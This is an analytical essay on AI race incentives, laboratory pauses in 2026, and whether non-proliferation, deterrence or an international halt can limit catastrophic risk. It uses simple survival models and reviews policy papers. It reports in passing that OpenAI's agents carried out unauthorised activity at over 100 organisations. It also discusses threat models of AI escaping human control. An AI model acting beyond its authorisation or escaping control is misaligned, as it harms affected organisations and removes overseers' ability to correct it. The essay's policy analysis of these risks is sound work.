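The shelved release didn't keep OpenAI out of the market for long either. By November the company was selling GPT-6.2 Astra as its flagship, according to prices Willison collected. It may well have fixed what was wrong with the earlier version. If it did, the episode shows a developer refusing to sell a faulty model, but doesn't show that the developer wanted to stop at that level of capability.

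### Slowing down if everyone does

In January, before these incidents, Hassabis and Amodei said they would slow down if their competitors did. In an essay that month, Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap", Quartz reported.

Employees said much the same in July in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in one version by 1,171 people at frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They believe there is a real risk that automated research will push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They add that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

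The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for a deliberate slowdown. They said these tools did not yet exist, and they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for coordination within the industry and between countries on the speed of development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Anthropic immediately committed to only one step, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Letting evaluators in could help competitors trust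 each other, but it doesn't commit either company to slowing down.

These statements seem to be more than public relations, since some of the signatories have a lot of money in the companies they want to slow down. But a developer can sincerely want a slower race and still have a growing incentive to keep racing. So although the statements are good evidence that developers see the danger, we can't reliably predict from them what developers will do while their rivals keep going.

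### Keeping the option to race

Laboratories were careful not to write rules for themselves that would bind them to stop alone. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

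The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first announce the change and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar clause, on the grounds that its own addition to the risk would then be small. This reasoning illustrates the hazard externality, because several developers who each correctly expect to add little to an existing danger can together add a great deal.

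These clauses show that the companies expected competition to make their promises harder to keep, but not that they have weakened their safeguards or will do so. Anthropic's change is especially informative because it came as its models were improving quickly and the promise was becoming more likely to matter. But one revised promise doesn't establish a trend, and the company may simply have decided that it should never have made the original one.

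The most prominent agreement between laboratories also leaves their speed alone. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what a company's models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
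- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although according to its text, turning the four layers into law over time may make sense. Gan concludes that the accord could lower risk through extra safety work but would not slow the race.

An agreement on speed might have been illegal, because competitors that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be lawful. The signatories may therefore have wanted a speed limit even though the accord doesn't include one.

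### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which it learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of safety than it could yet meet. It would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

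Anthropic had also already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, monitoring and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them. The company said it had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trained sensitive models on isolated computers.

Of the pauses in 2026, Anthropic's best fits the idea that the incentive to build riskier systems shrinks as the technology improves, because Anthropic acted before anything had gone wrong and without assurance that its rivals would wait. The pause is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the view that competition makes restraint impossible.

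But the delay was smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei said would make up for some of the lost time, though by no means all. Anthropic was also in a strong position, since its Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score of any model in Willison's autumn comparison. The two-team race model predicts that a leader can be careful, and Anthropic's revised policy allows for this. The case doesn't show whether a laboratory would pause while it was behind.

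Other developers gain from such a delay only if they respond to it. In Gan's main scenario, if just one of the three laboratories slows to the coordinated pace, the other two still spend 35% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 57%.

OpenAI responded within hours with a proposal, but didn't announce a delay of its own. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested a flexible limit on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. A company would have to show that it had reliable protection against the risks of each level before moving to it. They proposed measuring intelligence by how well a model predicts text, although Pachocki conceded that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes comparison hard. UA.News notes that they didn't say what role the government should play or what would happen to a company that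 broke the rules.

Amodei wants the law to prohibit companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability without matching safeguards. He also proposes an initial waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly stronger model to improve the next one. Safety work would get limited exceptions. If Congress passed such a law, it would address his complaint in January that nobody could enforce an agreement to slow down.

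### What a pause costs

A developer may pause because it no longer wants the next advance, or because it wants to make the next advance safely. The second kind of pause needs no change in the incentive. Suppose a delay costs a developer a fraction *c* of its position and lowers the hazard of its next step from $h_1$ to $h_2$. If it intends to take the step in either case, it does better to pause as long as

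$$(1-c)(1-h_2)>1-h_1.$$

The gain from the step doesn't affect whether a developer should pause first, because the developer expects to collect it either way. If a developer would lose 1% by pausing but cut the hazard from 10% to 8%, it should pause whether it expects a gain of 30% or 300%, and in both cases it will then take the step. A pause followed by a restart therefore shows how the developer weighs delay against danger, but not how much it expects to gain from the step.

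The danger a company weighs may be to its own business rather than a catastrophe. OpenAI had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might have sued or stopped buying from it. Companies can also lose staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. A company that cared only about customers, lawsuits and recruitment would still have had good reasons to stop for 11 days.

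Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives another reason to expect restarts. He calls Amodei's view the "operational excellence theory of alignment", meaning that AI will turn out very well if everyone does their job. He objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Even if the theory is wrong, someone who believes it has good reason to pause, do the job better and then continue.

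Delay may also shrink the American lead less than developers claim. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. On this estimate, restricting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it, and holding new models back for longer tests might barely reduce it.

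If that is right, a six-week delay matters little in the competition with China. It matters much more against American competitors, which release new models within weeks of each other. A laboratory may therefore find it easier to wait if all its American competitors also wait, even without any agreement from Chinese laboratories.

A delay could even be good for business. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that investors can see a path to profit more easily if laboratories slow down, because each new model costs so much more than the last. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after raising $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market flotation in history, and its shares rose 16% that day. But an analyst recommended the shares and they joined a major stock index on the same day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips,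 disagrees that the industry should slow down.

A laboratory can also benefit from calling for regulation. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this happens easily in AI. Companies usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, he argues, while the public is watching the AI debate closely and mostly distrusts the industry. Even so, a leading laboratory that expects a law to slow its rivals has a selfish reason to slow down first to appear credible.

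### A record over several generations

The pauses of 2026 are consistent with more than one answer because each happened once, under different conditions. A record of how long each laboratory was willing to delay to remove a similar amount of danger, across several generations of models, would be much more useful. In the formula above, a laboratory loses more from each week of delay when competition is fiercer. If progress is making competition fiercer, we should expect laboratories to accept shorter and shorter delays to fix comparable faults.

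| What to compare across generations | If the incentive is shrinking | If the incentive is growing |
|---|---|---|
| Delay accepted to fix a similar danger | Gets longer | Gets shorter |
| Reason for delays | Forecasts of danger are increasingly enough | Only serious incidents are enough |
| Rules that a new model is about to break | The developer keeps them and waits | The developer rewrites them |
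| Laboratories that are behind | Begin to wait as well | Take larger risks to catch up |

If none of these changes much, the incentive is probably staying about the same. The first row matters most because it compares similar cases. Longer pauses alone could just mean that the faults are getting worse.

For a fair comparison, outside evaluators would have to estimate the danger before a laboratory decided what to do, and record how far it was ahead of or behind its competitors. They would also need to know about pauses and restarts that companies don't announce. A laboratory that stopped one large training run and used the same computers for several smaller runs would not have slowed down much.

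A few generations would not be enough to show a trend. If delays had no trend, three of them would still come out in increasing order one time in six, but five would do so only one time in 120. The delays in 2026 came from two companies in about five months and concerned very different problems, so their order is weak evidence.

New laws could make companies' behavior harder to interpret. If every company had to wait 60 to 90 days before using a stronger model to build the next one, a wait of that length would show only that the company had complied. Evaluators would then learn more from how often companies waited longer than required and how hard they lobbied to shorten the wait.

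## When limiting who can build dangerous AI is enough

Limiting who can build dangerous AI does little to stop the developers that already can, so whether it is enough depends on how often those developers try to build it.

### Actors, attempts and catastrophes

Let *n* be the number of actors able to build a dangerous system, *q* the number of attempts each of them makes per year, and *p* the chance that an attempt ends in catastrophe. The yearly hazard is then about *n* × *q* × *p*, and the chance of surviving *T* years is

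$$S(T)=\exp\left(-\int_0^T n\,q\,p\;dt\right).$$

Non-proliferation holds down *n*, while the incentive to build riskier systems drives *q*. Safety methods and society's defences lower *p*.

Suppose five actors (*n* = 5) each make an attempt every five years (*q* = 0.2), and each attempt carries a 5% chance of catastrophe (*p* = 5%). The hazard then starts at 5% a year. These numbers are illustrative, like those in the earlier examples. The table shows the chance of surviving 20 years.

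| Attempts per actor | One actor | Five actors | Five actors, doubling every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve every five years | 93% | 71% | 37% |
| Stay constant | 82% | 37% | 0.4% |
| Double every five years | 34% | 0.4% | practically zero |

With five actors and a constant rate of attempts, this is Dewey's model with one project a year. The probability of survival falls to 14% after 40 years and keeps falling towards zero.

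If the number of attempts halves every five years, the remaining danger adds up to a finite amount, so the chance of surviving forever is still about 70%. This is the case where limiting *n* could be enough, although many people would object to a 30% chance of catastrophe.

But if *n* doubles as fast as *q* halves, the hazard never falls and the gain is lost. More generally, suppose *q* falls at a rate *b*, *n* rises at a rate *a*, and the hazard starts at $h_0$. The chance of surviving for all time is

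$$S_\infty=\exp\left(-\frac{h_0}{b-a}\right)$$

if *b* is greater than *a*, and zero otherwise. If *n* doubles every ten years instead of every five, for example, the chance is 49%. Non-proliferation doesn't have to stop *n* rising altogether, but it has to keep *n* rising more slowly than the incentive fades.

If *q* doubles every five years, halving *n* only delays each level of danger by five years. Even cutting the number of actors from five to one delays it by less than 12 years. One actor has a 34% chance of getting through the first 20 years without a catastrophe, but almost no chance of getting through 40.

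The formula is simpler than reality because *n* also affects *q*. In Polborn's decisive contest, for example, total risk is twice as high with two developers as with ten.

### Why the number of actors rises

How hard it is to keep *n* low depends on which systems a policy covers. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes policies aimed at frontier systems from those aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. Frontier policies require monitoring only the few organisations that can afford the largest training runs, which keep getting more expensive. Controlling a fixed capability means monitoring everyone who can afford it, a group that grows as the price falls. Toner observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

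*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to any given level falls about 1,000-fold in five years. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million to train today would cost $100,000 by then. Better algorithms probably account for much of the fall. Kembery also cites Ho and colleagues, who estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halves every 8.4 months. Over five years that would be about a 140-fold reduction, though their uncertainty range runs from 25-fold to 2,600-fold. Kembery accepts that progress could reach a ceiling.

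Kembery reports that Pilz, Heim and Brown describe an "access effect", in which greater efficiency makes malicious actors more likely to get dangerous capabilities. But greater efficiency also lets the richest developers build stronger systems for the same money. The number of actors with older capabilities can therefore grow quickly while the number at the frontier stays at five.

The leaders' own work also helps others catch up. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on textbook-style questions written by a larger model, and the Phi models matched or beat models with about twice as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Kembery adds that if frontier systems learn to do AI research, they may find ways to train dangerous models with much less computing power. He calls this a possible "slipstream effect". More attempts by the leaders would then increase the number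 of other actors able to make an attempt.

Some actors don't need to train a model at all. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, estimate that publicly available capabilities, whether from open models or paid access to closed ones, are at most a few months behind the frontier. Open models are harder to control, because a company can monitor its customers and cut them off but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. An actor who steals a frontier model can avoid both the lag and the cost of training.

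Wider access can be dangerous even if hardly anyone wants to cause harm. Suppose 500 groups can obtain a dangerous system, and each makes an attempt once in 500 years. Together they make one attempt a year, as many as the five laboratories in the example. If their attempts are as dangerous as the laboratories' attempts, the total hazard starts at 10% a year.

Perfect non-proliferation would remove the half of the risk that comes from the 500 groups. Over 20 years, this multiplies the chance of survival by about 2.7, whatever the laboratories do. If the laboratories' own attempts halve every five years, the chance rises from 26% to 71%. If their attempts double every five years, it rises only from 0.2% to 0.4%. Non-proliferation therefore raises the chance of survival most when the laboratories are becoming more careful.

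### Using stronger AI against weaker AI

Leaders can also use their better AI to protect people from other developers' AI. The newest model might find flaws in software before attackers with last year's model can exploit them, or help develop vaccines against viruses that an older model helped engineer. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases.

Kapoor and Narayanan find an encouraging precedent in fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. These tools have long found flaws on a scale people can't match, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. But somebody still has to fix the flaws, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk because many are poorly defended.

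AI can help with enforcement too. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) describes work at two American national laboratories on a model that detects anomalies in data from nuclear reprocessing plants, to warn inspectors when someone may be diverting material. Similar tools might detect hidden AI projects from chip purchases or electricity use.

The people hiding a project will have better AI as well. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) expect concealment methods to improve rapidly with commercial AI, while detection methods improve in jumps, usually after a crisis. Their model scores detection at 50 today and concealment at 20. They chose these scores as assumptions to reflect a consensus that detection is ahead, so the model illustrates how that lead could disappear but can't predict when.

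Using frontier AI for defence also adds to the hazard, because someone has to build it. Suppose the laboratories together add 5 percentage points a year to the hazard, and the 500 outside groups together add another 5. If the laboratories double their attempts to keep defences up to date, and this halves the hazard from the outsiders, the total rises from 10% to 12.5% a year. The extra attempts reduce the total only if the outsiders were originally adding more than 10 points. The argument for staying ahead is stronger if the laboratories would have made those attempts anyway.

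### Why there are only nine nuclear states

The strongest evidence that governments can hold down *n* comes from nuclear weapons. In March 1963, President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear-armed states within a decade. There are nine today. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) partly credit the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which exchanged civilian nuclear technology for restraint.

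By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should prohibit transfers of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. The superpowers began revising the draft in 1967, and the United Nations General Assembly approved it in June 1968. The final text required states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology.

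The historian Swango disputes that this was a bargain. He argues that the United States was not committed to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it helped some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was essential to winning over the states that had to give something up.

Civilian help may also have made proliferation easier. Several studies that Stafford and Trager cite, including one by Kroenig, suggest that states that receive technical help are more likely to pursue and eventually acquire weapons. But one of these studies also finds that states are less likely to start a weapons programme once they have joined the treaty.

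About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but about 30 of them have chosen not to. Some had an ally's promise of nuclear protection, and some valued help with civilian nuclear programs more than a bomb. The nuclear record supports limiting the number of dangerous actors, but much of its success came from changing what states wanted, which chip controls alone would not do.

Inspections have also failed at times. Allison and Herzog recount that inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret weapons programme until 1991, and that an illicit procurement network run by A. Q. Khan later exposed further gaps. Governments strengthened inspection methods after each discovery. They could learn this way because a secret programme usually takes years to produce a weapon, and a state that has a weapon may never use it. An undetected AI project, however, might cause a catastrophe the first time it succeeded.

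Limiting the number of nuclear states also did not stop the two superpowers from arming. They kept adding warheads to their intercontinental missiles for most of the Cold War, even while the total American stockpile was shrinking. They needed a separate agreement to limit their own weapons. The number of deployed warheads began to fall around the time they negotiated START I, which they signed in 1991 and which allowed each side about 6,000.

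### A bargain that lowers both *n* and *q*

Stafford and Trager ask whether a leader in AI could make a similar deal with a rival. In their model, two states each decide in every period whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, but may also cause a failure that harms both states. Any discovery may be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives its owner a lasting advantage.

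Under the deal, the laggard stops doing research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both return to competing permanently. The leader shares much less than under the full publication that slowed the race in Gan's model, because it keeps its lead.

Only one state now runs dangerous experiments, so *n* falls from two to one. Stafford and Trager also expect the leader to feel less pressure to cut corners, which would lower *q*. Their model does not include spending on safety, so they argue for this second benefit without deriving it from the model. With the numbers from the earlier example, the chance of surviving 20 years is 67% with two actors and 82% with one. If the remaining actor also makes half as many attempts, the chance rises to 90%.

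Whether both states accept the deal depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one example, research produces a discovery in 40% of periods, and each discovery has a one in ten chance of being the decisive one. A laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race. If it is three or more behind, it is so unlikely to win that the leader prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. Both accept the deal only when the gap is two. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect".

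Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm from losing to a quarter of its original value, the laggard would accept a deal whatever the gap between the two, but the leader would always refuse because it has less to fear from a race.

A larger reward for each ordinary advance, by contrast, makes a deal harder to reach, because the leader gives up more by sharing and the laggard gives up more by not doing its own research. Above some level of reward, no deal is possible, whatever the gap between them. A deal would therefore be easiest to reach if the value of each advance stayed moderate rather than growing.

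The leader can sometimes secure a deal by sharing technology when offering money would fail. A laggard that takes money and stops research falls further behind, until the leader no longer needs to pay it. If the laggard expects this, it will refuse the deal at the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

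Stafford and Trager also find cases where the deal holds even though the leader can't tell whether the laggard is doing secret research. A laggard that cheats still has to pay for its research and may cause a failure that reveals the cheating. In other cases, the laggard would gain by cheating, so the leader refuses to share anything.

The model has only two states, so it leaves out what happens if the shared technology leaks. A transfer that calms a rival government could also give hundreds of smaller groups access to a dangerous capability. The leader would need to choose technology that is valuable to the rival but of little use to terrorists, which is difficult when AI systems can do many jobs.

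### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on uranium and plutonium because producing them takes large facilities that are hard to hide. Toner imagines a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps falling. Eventually anyone with a big enough plot of land would be a suspect, since soil naturally contains a little uranium. Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to enriched uranium, and the number needed for a given capability similarly falls each year. Controls on chips are more promising at the frontier, where a training cluster may contain hundreds of thousands of chips.

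The value of nuclear weapons also levels off because, as Stafford and Trager put it, a state that can largely destroy its enemy doesn't need to be able to do it twice. They expect AI research to keep producing valuable new capabilities, so a leading state has more reason to continue developing AI. An agreement that restricts newcomers but not leaders is therefore riskier for AI than it was for nuclear weapons.

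A nuclear weapon also normally causes a catastrophe only if a state decides to use it. An advanced AI system might cause one that nobody intended, perhaps while its developer was still testing it. Letting only careful developers build dangerous AI may therefore not remove much of the danger, even though letting only careful governments have nuclear weapons does.

Finally, governments controlled the programmes that the nuclear treaty covered, whereas companies are building most advanced AI. Pan and Cheng doubt that existing nuclear institutions could oversee AI, because the main forums are deadlocked or need consensus, and the IAEA has no mandate to monitor AI models that terrorists might use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that countries could require approval before dangerous projects go ahead, while a new international agency monitors and harmonises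 their rules. Such an agency would affect *q* as well as *n*, because it could restrain developers that already have the technology.

### Threatening the leaders

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that keeping AI away from terrorists won't restrain the great powers. They therefore combine non-proliferation with deterrence by the threat of sabotage. They also want states to stay competitive by using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces.

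This plan assumes that powerful states will continue to have a strong incentive to pull ahead. It is meant to lower *q* by making the attempt less likely to succeed. Suppose that a step offers a 30% gain at a 5% hazard, and that sabotage would cancel the gain and reduce the developer's position by 20%. A developer that cares about the average result takes the step unless the chance of sabotage is about 50% or more. If the gain grows to 100%, the chance of sabotage has to be about 79% to deter the developer, so the threat has to become more credible as the gain grows.

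Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, worry that this arrangement may be unstable. Security at the main projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see what was happening and interfere. Striking this balance may be possible while training needs huge data centres, but could become much harder if developers need less hardware. Sabotage could also lead to war, which the formula leaves out.

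The drive to stay competitive may work against deterrence. A country with a larger AI industry can better withstand pressure from rivals, but it also has more companies and officials who want to build the next system. Hendrycks and colleagues want to preserve competition in ordinary uses of AI while preventing a final race for dominance. It is unclear whether governments could tell the two apart in time.

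### Stopping the leaders too

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. They compare a halt with three alternatives and rate the risks of each.

| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful rule or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
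| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are judgements, not measurements. The second row shows why MIRI doesn't think limiting the number of developers is enough. A successful American project would keep dangerous systems away from terrorists, but Barnett and Scher expect a high risk that its own AI would escape control. They regard loss of control as the default outcome if anybody soon builds AI far more capable than people.

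MIRI's case rests mainly on *p* in the formula. If only one actor remains but each of its attempts has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 20 years is 14%, compared with 37% for five actors at a 5% risk per attempt. With five actors at a 50% risk, it would be only about 3%, even if the rate of attempts halved every five years. MIRI therefore needs to assume only that the incentive won't fade before somebody makes a fatal attempt, not that it is growing.

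In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe uses of AI. The agreement would last until development could continue without the risks they describe. Barnett and Scher think gaining the understanding needed for that might take decades.

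The halt's greatest weakness is its length. If training costs kept falling at close to the recent rate, secret projects would become easier every year, and governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller collections of chips. A halt that covered research into more efficient algorithms would slow this down, but researchers can share ideas much more easily than data centres. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. If *p* is closer to 1% than to 50%, many people would think a halt isn't worth these drawbacks.

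But a government can prepare for a halt before deciding whether it needs one. Barnett and Scher call the necessary laws, institutions and monitoring an "off switch". *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes a similar case for "building the brakes", so that people can slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears. Preparing is easier to defend than halting immediately because it is useful across a wide range of beliefs about *p*. The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November 2026 would be a modest brake, though it wouldn't limit the number of laboratories.

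### Using the delay

Toner wants policymakers to treat the gap between the first dangerous model and widely available copies as an "adaptation buffer" and use it to prepare for misuse, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and helping power grid operators improve their security. She supports limited measures to lengthen the buffer, such as delaying the release of open models. But she thinks trying to prevent access indefinitely would be ineffective and would threaten freedom.

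Even if everyone eventually gets access to a dangerous capability, delaying its spread can prevent a lot of harm. Suppose that a capability would create a 10% annual risk of catastrophe if it spread today, and that preparation halves this risk every year. If the capability spreads after six months, the total chance of a catastrophe is about 10%. If it spreads after 18 months, the chance is about 5%. But if nobody prepares, the extra year only postpones the danger.

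In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that controlling which AI systems people develop and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also blocks beneficial uses. They present adaptation as a complement to such controls, since society can reduce the harm from a capability even after it has spread.

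Toner's argument does not depend on the laboratories' incentive. It concerns people who misuse a capability after someone else has developed it, and she expects some of them to try regardless of what the laboratories do. She explicitly excludes the risk that AI systems themselves take control, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to that risk.

The incentive to build riskier systems still affects how well Toner's adaptation strategy works, because faster development gives society less time to adapt to each new danger. Toner is pessimistic about how the world would cope if several threats arrived within a few years. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no time to prepare. Adaptation works best if the leading developers are slowing down, or if defences against one capability also protect people from the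 next.

### Living with many developers

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Toner and reject non-proliferation, with limited exceptions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that enforcement would have to become harsher as the cost of building them fell. Restricting AI to a few companies would also create single points of failure. One flaw could expose thousands of businesses that used the same model, and fewer independent researchers would have the access needed to find it.

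Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it. For example, a company can't reliably build a model that refuses to help with fraud, because writing a persuasive email is usually harmless. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message. In the formula, this means letting *n* rise and lowering *p*. If the number of actors grew a hundredfold and their behaviour stayed the same, each attempt would have to become a hundred times less dangerous to keep the hazard constant. That is ambitious, but a single good defence can protect against all the attempts at once.

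Narayanan and Kapoor also assume, optimistically, that governments can reduce companies' incentive to build riskier systems, even if customers want ever more capable ones. They think races to neglect safety happen because companies can pass the costs to other people, and that such races end when regulation makes companies bear those costs. Mining, meatpacking and aviation all had such races. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit.

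The car industry is a favourable example because crashes are visible and can usually be traced to the car that caused them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media has gone worse, partly because its harms are hard to trace to a particular product. They also exclude military AI, where a government may want the capability too much to punish its supplier. For civilian uses, they see no straightforward reason for countries to race, because the harm from careless adoption falls mainly on the country that allows it. That reasoning doesn't cover harms that cross borders, such as those from a pathogen or an escaped AI system.

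Lawsuits also can't make a company pay more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $100 trillion of damage, it would bear at most 1% of the cost. After a catastrophe that killed everyone, there would be nobody to sue. Licences and inspections avoid this problem because they apply before any damage is done, but they work only if regulators can recognise a dangerous system by then.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider a catastrophe from AI that acts against its makers' intentions speculative, so they are more comfortable with a large *n*. They accept that non-proliferation might help contain a superintelligence, and that spreading open models could make one harder to control. They therefore disagree with MIRI about both *p* and the incentive. Someone who is unsure which side is right can still support better cybersecurity, disease monitoring and accident reporting, which Kapoor and Narayanan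 expect to help either way.

Pan and Cheng would also make companies bear the cost in advance, through a global tax on AI products that rises with each product's potential to help people make weapons of mass destruction. Developers could reduce their tax by adding safeguards or restricting access, and would receive credits for contributing to defence. Governments would find the danger hard to measure, and someone who had already downloaded a free model could ignore the tax.

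The tax would also have to rise with the gain from building riskier systems. At a hazard of 10%, a developer that expects a 30% gain will stop if the tax exceeds about 19% of the value of its current position. If it expects a 100% gain, the tax has to exceed about 89%. Pan and Cheng have a moderate tax in mind, which could encourage safeguards at either level of gain but would stop a developer only if the gain was small.
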